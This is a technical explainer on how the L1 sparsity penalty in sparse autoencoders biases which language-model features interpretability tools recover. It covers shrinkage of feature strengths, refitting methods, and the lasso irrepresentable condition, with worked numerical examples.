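# How the choice of sparsity penalty biases which internal features interpretability tools recover

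## What does a sparsity penalty do in a tool that finds features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few components at a time. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because the raw activity is hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE is meant to replace such neurons with components that each track one property. During training, a sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from using many components at once, and this penalty determines which of many possible explanations of the activity the SAE returns. Statisticians had studied the most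 common version of the penalty for more than 25 years before researchers applied it to language models, and they knew that it distorts results in predictable ways.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied.

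Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature, meaning a property the model itself represents, has its own direction in activation space. When several features are active on a token, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) supported this picture with evidence from earlier models, such as word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

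A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more features than that if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. To demonstrate it, they trained tiny networks to store five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

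Superposition causes interference between features. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Suppose that only feature 3 is active on some token, with strength 2. The activation vector is then (1.2, 1.6). The obvious way to measure a feature is to take the inner product of this vector with the feature's direction, multiplying entry by entry and adding up. This correctly gives 2 for feature 3, but it also gives 1.2 for feature 1 and 1.6 for feature 2, which are both inactive. In general, the reading for a feature equals its true strength plus, for every other active feature, that feature's strength times the inner product of the two directions (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the harm to positive inner products, since they produce spurious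 activity.

Overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 keep the arithmetic easy, but the usual theory assumes much smaller ones. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state it as three conditions:

- there are many more directions than dimensions;
- no two directions, scaled to length 1, have an inner product larger in size than some small ε;
- at most k features are active in any one activation vector, where k is far below the total number of features.

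### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An ordinary autoencoder can compress its input by passing it through a layer with fewer units than the input has entries (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). An SAE can have more units, called latents, than the input has entries, as long as few of them are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

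The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z of latent strengths:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each latent has one direction, and the set of directions is the dictionary. A latent is a unit of the tool, and nothing guarantees that it matches a feature of the model. Training adjusts W, b, c and the whole dictionary so as to minimise, on average over the training data,

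loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Training requires only activation vectors, without labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), another early application to language models, also notes this advantage.

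Reconstruction error alone cannot pick out an explanation. Suppose an SAE has three latents with exactly the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ above, and set the constants b to zero. The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) then has many perfect reconstructions. For any t between 0 and 2, the strengths 0.6(2 − t), 0.8(2 − t) and t rebuild it exactly. Three of these solutions are:

| Strengths of latents 1, 2, 3 | Number active (L0) | Sum of strengths (L1) | Sum of squares |
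|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 (the truth) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) shows that when there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many lists of strengths fit each activation vector, so the tool needs another rule for choosing among them. Sparsity can serve as that rule, and it greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed to recover the features. In the paper's example, a model has a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity need roughly 920 dimensions to recover the active features, ignoring a constant factor in the formula, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for sparse recovery but far too few for a linear readout.

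### Why the sum replaced the count

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a target L0 of 80 or 160 and dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so at most about 1% of the latents are active at once. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) notes that the builder of an SAE sets L0 to balance readability against reconstruction, whereas in the classical theory of sparse signals the number of active components is a property of the data.

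A penalty on L0 would be the most direct way to favour using few latents, but it is very hard to optimise exactly. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 latents out of 4,096, and the general problem of finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The count also doesn't work with gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent changes each number a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it needs a slope. He and colleagues note that the count is piecewise constant, meaning flat with sudden jumps. In the table, moving from the second row to the true solution means raising t from 0 to 2. The count jumps from 2 to 3 as soon as t rises above 0, stays there, and falls to 1 only when t reaches 2. But the sum of strengths equals 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls steadily, so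 small steps lead to the right answer.

A penalty on the sum of squares also has a slope, but among these perfect reconstructions it favours the bottom row of the table, where all three latents are active. The two penalties differ near zero. L1 adds the same amount to the loss for each unit of strength, however weak the latent is, so a latent ends up at exactly zero if activating it would improve the fit by less than that amount per unit. Under a squared penalty, the amount added per unit shrinks towards zero as the latent weakens, so weak latents stay active. Another advantage of L1 is that it makes the loss convex when the dictionary is held fixed, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best possible.

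L1 became the usual substitute for these reasons, though Gao and colleagues call it an imperfect approximation of L0. L0 penalizes all active latents equally, while L1 penalizes stronger ones more and so reduces their strength. This is one reason newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU control the number of active latents more directly.

Choosing a penalty also means making an assumption about the model under study. Mencattini and colleagues, drawing on work by Lubana and colleagues, explain that if the noise is Gaussian, minimising the loss is the same as finding the most probable feature strengths under a prior that favours sparse ones. The prior also treats each token as independent of its neighbours. If these assumptions are wrong, they can bias the result however much data the researcher collects.

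### The link to lasso regression

In ordinary regression, a statistician models an outcome as a weighted sum of predictors and chooses the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the squared error. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, added a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Some coefficients then become exactly zero, which makes the model shorter and easier to read. The method is more often written with a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute values instead of the limit.

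Explaining one activation vector with a fixed dictionary is a regression of this kind. The entries of the activation vector are the observations, the dictionary directions are the predictors, and the latent strengths are the coefficients. Each token has its own regression, which with Bricken and colleagues' figures has 512 observations and 4,096 predictors. Chaudhry and colleagues state that, for a fixed dictionary, the ideal strengths are the lasso solution and the SAE learns to approximate it. Proven results about the lasso therefore give predictions about SAEs, although the analogy is loose in three places.

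**The encoder works in one pass.** Exact lasso solvers repeat a small correction many times for each input, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, while an SAE encoder does one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, no encoder of this form recovers every sparse combination, even where a better method could. This shortfall, called the "amortisation gap", arises because the ReLU's inputs are a linear map of x, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as x itself. Bricken and colleagues knowingly chose the weaker encoder because it scales to very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself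 cannot access.

Lasso users start with known predictors, and Zhao notes that the classical theorems on sparse recovery also assume a known dictionary. SAE training learns the dictionary and the coefficients together, so it can lower the loss without finding features. For example, doubling the length of every direction and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Other problems have no such simple fix. If two features always occur together, Zhao notes, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector, without explaining anything.

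Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which of these two departures matters more. On synthetic data, they gave an iterative solver the true dictionary, and it recovered the active features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. When they gave the same solver a dictionary learned by an SAE, recovery was still poor because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. This is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, but it suggests that the dictionary is the larger problem, at least in these tests. Lasso theory applies most directly to the penalty's effect once the dictionary is given. The penalty's effect on the dictionary during training largely has to be studied by experiment.

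**Strengths cannot be negative.** Lasso coefficients can be positive or negative, but the ReLU removes negative strengths, so *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) writes the SAE problem with an explicit constraint that strengths are at least zero. A property with two opposite poles along one direction then needs a separate latent for each pole. The variant in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* relaxes the constraint and lets latents carry a sign. The non-negativity constraint is the mildest of the three departures, since a lasso with non-negative coefficients is still a lasso, with slightly different conditions.

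### Three kinds of error

The example with three directions also shows how an SAE can go wrong. Only feature 3 is active, with strength 2.

- **Wrong strength.** Latent 3 is active and the others are silent, but its strength comes out at 1.7, say. The support, meaning the set of active latents, is correct.
- **Wrong support.** Latents 1 and 2 are active at 1.2 and 1.6, and latent 3 is silent. Two absent features appear to be present and the real one is missing, although the reconstruction is perfect.
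- **No latent at all.** The dictionary has no direction close to (0.6, 0.8), so no choice of strengths could reveal feature 3.

In this example, reconstruction error reveals the wrong strength, which does the least damage, but not the wrong support. It can also fail to reveal a missing latent. If the dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂, the SAE again returns 1.2 and 1.6 and rebuilds the activation vector exactly. The output on this token is the same as with the wrong support, but the remedy is different. A better penalty or encoder could activate an existing latent, but adding a missing direction requires changing the dictionary through more latents, more data or different training. Adding latents does not always help, because some may never activate. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

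Swapping in a good solver, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did, can separate the two cases, because any errors that remain suggest a problem with the dictionary. This check is straightforward on synthetic data because the experimenter wrote the list of true features. No such list exists for a real language model, so researchers have to rely on the few properties they already know how to label.

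## Why does the L1 penalty understate feature strength?

When a latent reconstructs its feature perfectly, the squared error is at its minimum, so lowering the latent's strength slightly adds almost no error. But it reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to the decrease, so training settles on a strength below the true one. The size of this shortfall is easy to derive for a single isolated feature.

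### Soft thresholding

Take a feature with true strength g whose direction is perpendicular to those of all other active features, and a latent with exactly the same direction, of length 1. Wright and Sharkey, who drew attention to this problem in SAEs in 2024, divided the squared error by d, the number of entries in the activation vector, and gave the penalty a weight c. If the latent's strength is a, the loss on a token where the feature is active is

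loss = (g − a)²/d + ca

The slope of this loss with respect to a is c − 2(g − a)/d, which is zero when a = g − cd/2. If g is smaller than cd/2, that value is negative. The ReLU rules out negative strengths, so the best choice is then zero. In one formula:

a = max(g − cd/2, 0)

With the undivided squared error of the previous section, the shortfall is λ/2. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding because it sets values below cd/2 to zero and lowers the rest by cd/2 instead of leaving them unchanged. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the LASSO Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, give it as the lasso solution for perpendicular predictors and trace it to 1994 work by Donoho and Johnstone.

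Wright and Sharkey used d = 512 and c = 0.002, so cd/2 is 0.512:

| True strength | Learned strength | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.488 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The L1 penalty understates every feature's strength by the same amount, so weak features are understated by a larger fraction. This amount does not depend on how often a feature occurs. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, its average loss is p times the expression above, and multiplying by p does not change where the minimum occurs.

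How much the L1 penalty understates a latent's strength also depends on the overlap between directions. *Trust, but verify* (Lederer, 2013) derives the gap between lasso coefficients and unpenalized least-squares coefficients for the same predictors. Applied to two active latents whose directions have inner product ρ, the result shows that the penalty reduces each latent's strength by 0.512/(1 + ρ). The reduction is 0.32 if ρ is 0.6, and 1.28 if ρ is −0.6.

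With three active latents, L1 can overstate the strength of one. Suppose latents 1 and 2 are perpendicular and latent 3 has an inner product of 0.6 with both. If all three true strengths are 2, the L1 solution is 1.27, 1.27 and 2.37. Latent 3 points partly along both of the others, so it can replace some of each and lower the total penalty. The sum of the strengths still falls, from 6 to 4.9. L1 therefore understates the strength of isolated features and the total strength, but not the strength of every latent on every token.

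### The shortfall in a small language model

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, an open language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, of which 13 to 81 were active on an average token. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

Missing latents can also shorten an SAE's reconstructions, so a short reconstruction does not prove that the L1 penalty is responsible. If an SAE lacks latents for part of the activity, it leaves that part out, and even the best least-squares reconstruction is then shorter than the original. The same caution applies to the "feature shrinkage ratio" that Chaudhry and colleagues log as a sign of SAE health, which compares the summed absolute size of the reconstruction with that of the original.

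A more direct test is to remove the penalty and see whether the strengths rise. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder so that the same latents fired on the same tokens. They gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, then trained these factors and the decoder without the L1 term. The length ratios in the first five layers rose to between 92% and 98%. Squared error fell by about 9%, averaged over the layers.

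They also measured perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing the model's activation vectors with an SAE's reconstructions raises perplexity, and the refit removed about 24% of this increase. Adjusting only the scaling factors, with the decoder's directions fixed, gave reductions of 6% and 16%. Training the original SAE for the same extra time gave reductions of only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the extra training did not cause the refit's improvements.

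The penalty clearly suppressed strengths in these SAEs, but about 91% of the squared error remained after the refit. Part of that remainder may still be shrinkage, because the refit multiplies each latent by a single factor, which cannot reverse a subtraction. Suppose the penalty lowers a latent's strengths on two tokens from 1 and 5 to 0.488 and 4.488. The best single factor, 1.125, raises these to 0.55 and 5.05, so the strong activation is nearly right but the weak one is still about 45% too low.

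Wright and Sharkey also tried training the encoder without the penalty, but far more latents then became active. They still needed the penalty to keep the explanation sparse, even though it distorted the feature strengths.

### The unexpected role of firing frequency

Wright and Sharkey compared the correction the derivation predicts for each latent with the correction the refit made in layer 5. The results for strength were close to the theory. Weaker latents received larger scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's average strength. The absolute increase in strength was almost uncorrelated with the latent's strength (−0.08), as expected if every latent loses the same amount.

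Latents that fired often needed more upward correction than those that fired rarely, although frequency should not have mattered. The scaling factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of firing frequency, and 0.65 after controlling for strength. The pattern also held for the absolute increase, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.65 with the control.

This kind of refit doesn't show that SAEs report the strengths of rare features more accurately, because it cannot detect a second cause of low strengths that Wright and Sharkey point to, called regression dilution. In a regression, noise in the predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero, because some of the predictor's variation is unrelated to the outcome. Noise in the outcome makes the slope less certain but leaves it correct on average.

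An SAE's encoder has a noisy predictor of this kind. Its reading for one feature includes interference from all the others. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is active, and interference adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The best linear estimate multiplies changes in the reading by

variance of the feature / (variance of the feature + variance of the noise)

The multiplier is 0.9 for a feature active on 10% of tokens (variance 0.09), and 0.09 for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens (variance about 0.001). A real encoder can set a threshold that ignores most of the interference, so the effect should be much smaller. But the rarer a feature is, the larger the share of its latent's activations that are false alarms, and these lower the strength that minimises the error.

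Refitting the decoder cannot correct this understatement when a latent also fires on tokens that lack its feature, because the refit uses only the encoder's output. If a latent fires equally strongly on 100 tokens, but its feature is present, with strength 1, on only 50 of them, the output that minimises squared error is 0.5. Refitting the scaling factor gives 0.5 again, so the latent appears to need no correction, even though its output is half the true strength whenever the feature is present. A more accurate estimate would require an encoder that separates the two groups of tokens.

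Regression dilution therefore explains why a small correction is no evidence that a rare latent's strength is right, but it does not explain the correlation with frequency. Wright and Sharkey expected the refit to show no such correlation because the decoder cannot undo dilution. Overlap may explain the correlation, since the shortfall depends on which latents fire together and frequent latents share more tokens with others, but the experiment did not test this. The analysis also left out the least frequent latents, which were effectively dead and barely changed in the refit. Its results do not cover features so rare that no working latent represents them.

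### Refitting each token separately

Gao and colleagues used a more flexible test in 2024. They ran the encoder on an activation vector and fixed the set of active latents. They then searched for the non-negative strengths that minimised the reconstruction error with the decoder unchanged. Because each token gets its own strengths, the refit can undo a subtraction, which is impossible with a fixed factor per latent. Gao and colleagues note that earlier methods in statistics and signal processing, including the relaxed lasso of 2007, contain the same step.

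The test covered SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest latents on each token and need no L1 penalty. Refitting the feature strengths raised them on average in the L1 SAEs but did not consistently raise or lower them in the TopK SAEs. Reconstruction and next-token prediction improved in both. Refitting closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage.

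Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The two SAEs had 128 latents each, with about four active at a time:

| SAE | Fall in squared error after refitting | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The last column is the evidence for shrinkage. The fall in error doesn't show shrinkage, because TopK's error also fell by almost two thirds with no overall rise in strength. TopK strengths were often wrong too, but they were too high about as much as too low.

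The 91.2% is also weak evidence of how much error shrinkage causes in language models. A refit that can adjust four strengths to match only eight numbers can remove a lot of error, whatever its cause. Wright and Sharkey's SAEs had at most about 80 active latents for 512 numbers, and their refit had to use the same factors on every token.

Even without an L1 penalty, the encoder remains a source of error. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionaries from SAEs trained on synthetic data but replaced the encoders with an iterative solver. In the smallest setting, with about 3,000 features, the correlation between estimated and true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the L1 SAE and from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK. The solver could also change which latents were active, so these gains reflect both better selection and better strength estimates. The solver hardly helped when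 the dictionary was poor, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests.

Features can also weaken each other before the activation vector reaches the SAE. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs with no L1 penalty and still find strengths that shrink or vanish. In one of their examples, two features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions. They mostly cancel, so the SAE outputs 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

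Refitting would change nothing here, because 0.2 and 0 already reconstruct the activation vector perfectly and the vector no longer contains evidence of the larger values. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in the limit where features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. The refit test is therefore good at detecting systematic bias from the penalty, but passing it does not show that the reported strengths match those in the model.

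### When wrong strengths matter

For an isolated feature, shrinkage is often harmless. Subtracting a constant from a latent's activations preserves their order, so the latent still fires most strongly on the same tokens. Shrinkage therefore has little effect on the labels researchers assign by reading a latent's strongest examples.

Ratios between strengths are less reliable. True strengths of 5 and 1 become 4.488 and 0.488, so a fivefold difference appears to be about ninefold. When directions overlap, even the order can change. If the three overlapping latents from earlier have true strengths of 2.5, 2.5 and 2, the L1 solution is 1.77, 1.77 and 2.37, and the weakest feature appears strongest. Bal warns about using recovered strengths to rank features, make comparisons across inputs, or set thresholds for alarms.

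The damage is worst for weak signals, which can disappear entirely. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this had led to false conclusions about what training adds to a model. They studied crosscoders, which are variants of SAEs trained on two models at once, here the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has a single strength but two directions, one for each model, and the L1 penalty grows with the length of both. If a concept contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, which makes it look as if chat training created the concept.

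The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model. To check them, Minder and colleagues adapted Wright and Sharkey's scaling idea. For each latent, they measured how much of it was present in the base model activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, relative to the same quantity for the chat model. This ratio should be close to zero for a latent specific to the chat model, but for some latents it was as high as 0.5.

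Most of the 3,176 latents failed either this check or a second one, which tested whether the crosscoder had reconstructed a latent's concept in the base model from other latents. Shrinkage was only one of two causes. Both problems almost disappeared in a crosscoder that used a variant of TopK instead of L1.

Strengths also matter when researchers use latents to change a model's behaviour. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 12 latents related to singular and plural subjects in Llama-3.1-8B. They transferred the difference in these latents' strengths from one sentence to another and checked whether the model now preferred "are" to "is", or the reverse. With the encoder's strengths, the model's preference matched the other sentence in 175 of 304 cases.

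Zhang and colleagues then refitted the strengths without allowing any new latents to fire. When they scaled the new intervention to the same overall size as the old one, it lost 11 of the 175 successes and gained one elsewhere. When they instead matched the two interventions by their overall effect on the model's predictions, every outcome was the same. The choice of strengths therefore changed about 4% of the outcomes, and only when the interventions were matched by size. The experiment did not isolate L1 shrinkage, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat the encoder's result as the correct one.

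### Refitting after selection

The simplest correction would be to add 0.512 back to every active latent. This is exact for isolated features but wrong when feature directions overlap. It also gives no way to distinguish a feature that the penalty removed from one that was never there.

Statisticians usually use the lasso only to choose predictors, then discard its coefficients and fit new ones by ordinary least squares. Zhang and Huang likewise note that choosing a model with the lasso does not require using its estimates. Gated SAEs apply the same idea inside the encoder by computing which latents are active separately from how strong they are.

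*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) proves that refitting has a smaller bias than the lasso and that, as the amount of data grows, its error shrinks at least as fast as the lasso's. This holds even if the lasso misses some relevant predictors, because those it misses have relatively small coefficients, so leaving them out does little harm to the fit. The guarantee is reassuring for someone who wants accurate predictions, but much less so for someone looking for a weak feature, which the lasso may have missed.

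Some shrinkage can also be useful. When the data are noisy, an unpenalised fit also fits the noise, and pulling coefficients towards zero reduces that error. In the simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 2017), the lasso generally predicted better than best subset selection, which does not shrink, when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and generally worse when the signal was strong. A simplified relaxed lasso, which undoes an adjustable part of the shrinkage, performed best overall. *On Lasso refitting strategies* (2017) defines a refit as any change to the lasso's coefficients that lowers the squared error, so full least squares is only one of many possible refits. Some of these refits also keep the sign of every coefficient, much as the SAE tests keep every strength non-negative.

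In Lederer's simulations, full refitting cut the prediction error by 88% when only 2 of 1,000 predictors were relevant and the predictors were almost uncorrelated. With 20 relevant predictors and strong correlations, it raised the prediction error by 11%, and the refitted coefficients were further from the truth than all zeros would have been. SAEs often have dozens of active latents with overlapping directions, which is closer to the second case, although the overlaps may be much weaker than the correlations Lederer simulated.

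Refitting is most likely to go wrong when the wrong latents were selected, because it cannot replace one latent with another. In the previous section's wrong-support example, an L1 penalty would leave latents 1 and 2 somewhat below 1.2 and 1.6, and the small remaining error would be a sign of trouble. Refitting restores exactly 1.2 and 1.6 and brings the error to zero, so the error no longer gives any sign that the explanation is wrong.

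Refitting a finished SAE also leaves its dictionary unchanged, even though understated strengths affected every update of the decoder's directions during training. Choi and colleagues therefore refit the strengths before each update, and their method recovered both the dictionary and the strengths almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. They also replaced the encoder with an iterative solver and discouraged similar latents from firing together, so refitting may account for only part of the improvement.

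## When does the L1 penalty select the wrong features?

Refitting cannot correct a wrong choice of latents. Whether an L1 penalty selects the right ones depends mainly on how much the inactive latents overlap with the active ones. If the overlap is too large, the penalty activates latents whose features are absent, and no penalty weight prevents this. Statisticians call this limit on overlap the irrepresentable condition, and it applies to the exact lasso solution for a known dictionary.

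### A false latent in a small dictionary

Take a dictionary with three directions of length 1. The directions u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular, and v has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. The three overlapping latents in the previous section had the same geometry, but this time the feature for v is absent. Features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, so the activation vector is u₁ + u₂. The numbers below are an original calculation and not a published result, although Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, and Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, analyse close relatives of the example. The loss is

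loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

Halving the squared error makes the shortfall for an isolated feature λ instead of λ/2.

Suppose λ is 0.1. If latent v stays at zero, the best strengths for the other two are 0.9 each, and the loss is 0.1900. But strengths of 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071 give a loss of 0.1893, which is the minimum. The improvement is tiny, but it is enough to activate a latent whose feature is absent. A larger λ makes the error worse:

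| λ | Latents u₁ and u₂ (true strength 1 each) | Latent v (true strength 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

When the L1 penalty is above about 0.47, the false latent is the strongest of the three. Between 0.7 and 1.2, it is the only active latent, so the explanation includes one absent feature and omits both real ones. From 1.2, no latents are active.

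Zhao and Yu trace this kind of error to shrinkage. When λ is 0.1 and only the correct latents are active, the penalty leaves a tenth of each feature unexplained, for a total of 0.1(u₁ + u₂). This remainder has an inner product of 0.1 with u₁ and u₂ but 0.12 with v, so activating v reduces the reconstruction error more per unit of activation than strengthening the correct latents does. A penalty that levels off for strong latents would leave no such remainder.

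### Deriving the condition

The general rule follows from two facts about the lowest-loss solution. Let r be the residual, x − x̂. Raising a latent's strength by a small amount δ changes the loss by about (λ − d·r)δ, where d is the latent's direction. At the minimum, two things must therefore hold:

- For every active latent, d·r = λ. Otherwise a small change in its strength would lower the loss.
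- For every inactive latent, d·r ≤ λ. Otherwise activating it would lower the loss.

Now suppose the solution has exactly the right support. Both x and x̂ are then combinations of the truly active directions, so r is one too. Write D for the matrix with these directions as its columns, and **1** for a list of ones. The only combination whose inner product with every active direction is λ is

r = λD(DᵀD)⁻¹**1**

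For an inactive latent with direction d, the second fact then requires λdᵀD(DᵀD)⁻¹**1** ≤ λ. The penalty weight cancels, which is why no choice of λ can help. What remains, apart from the borderline case of equality, is the irrepresentable condition for non-negative strengths:

dᵀD(DᵀD)⁻¹**1** < 1

The condition requires that when each inactive latent's direction is approximated as well as possible by a weighted sum of the active directions, the weights total less than 1. In the example, the best approximation of v is 0.6u₁ + 0.6u₂, so the weights total 1.2 and the condition fails.

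The ordinary lasso allows negative coefficients, so its condition replaces **1** with the signs of the true coefficients and requires the absolute value of the total to be below 1. Zhao and Yu showed that signs can decide the outcome by simulating a false predictor whose best approximation had weights of 2/3 on each of two relevant predictors. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the total was 4/3, and the lasso selected the false predictor first and never dropped it. With coefficients of −2 and 3, the weights cancelled and the lasso could find the right model. SAE strengths are all positive, so they cannot cancel this way, but a large negative total does no harm. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) likewise treats a non-negative version of the condition as necessary for the non-negative lasso.

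The L1 penalty's choice also depends on the overlap among the active latents. If u₁ and u₂ had an inner product of ρ instead of 0, the total would be 1.2/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.3, the total would be 0.92, and the L1 penalty would select the correct features. At ρ = −0.2, the total would rise to 1.5.

Many small overlaps can together make the lasso select a false predictor. Javanmard and Montanari consider k perpendicular active predictors and one false predictor that overlaps equally with all of them. The lasso includes the false one when each overlap exceeds 1/k. This limit is 0.5 for two active latents and 0.0125 for 80. For a single active latent it is 1, which another latent reaches only if it has the same direction.

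### Sign consistency and minimum strength

Three papers reached the condition independently in 2006. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the lasso to find each variable's neighbours in a network of variables. They called their version neighbourhood stability, because it essentially holds if a small enough penalty leaves the set of neighbours unchanged. Zhao and Yu introduced the name "irrepresentable condition". In *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, Zou derived a similar necessary condition and showed that it always holds with only two predictors, so three is the smallest number that can cause the failure.

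Zhao and Yu's theorems are about sign consistency. A method is sign consistent if the probability that it gets the sign of every coefficient right, including the zeros, approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. This is slightly stricter than finding the right support, since a positive coefficient estimated as negative counts as an error, but the two are the same for SAEs.

The weak form of the condition requires the total to be below 1, while the strong form requires it to stay below 1 by a fixed margin η as the data grow. For a fixed set of predictors and coefficients, Zhao and Yu proved that the strong form is sufficient for sign consistency, with a penalty weight chosen in advance. They also proved that the weak form is necessary, even if the statistician can choose the best weight after seeing each dataset. The two forms differ only slightly, so the condition is almost necessary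 and sufficient.

The limit "as the data grow" has no direct counterpart in an SAE, because each token has its own regression and training on more tokens adds no observations to that regression. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) gives a version for a fixed dataset without noise, which fits SAEs better. If the condition holds, the lasso activates no false predictor. If the lasso recovers the right support, the total is at most 1, as in the derivation above.

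Real activation vectors also contain activity that the dictionary cannot represent. This activity acts as noise, so it also matters by how much the condition holds or fails. Zhao and Yu generated 100 random sets of 32 predictors, 5 of them relevant, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. The condition failed in 67 sets. Some penalty weight gave the right model in almost every run when the total was below 0.8, but in almost no runs when it was well above 1.3.

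Correct selection also requires keeping the real latents, which the penalty can remove. In the derivation, the strengths on the correct support are the true strengths minus λ(DᵀD)⁻¹**1**, which is the general form of the previous section's shortfall. Each true strength must exceed its shortfall, a requirement called the minimum-strength or beta-min condition. For perpendicular active latents, the minimum is λ.

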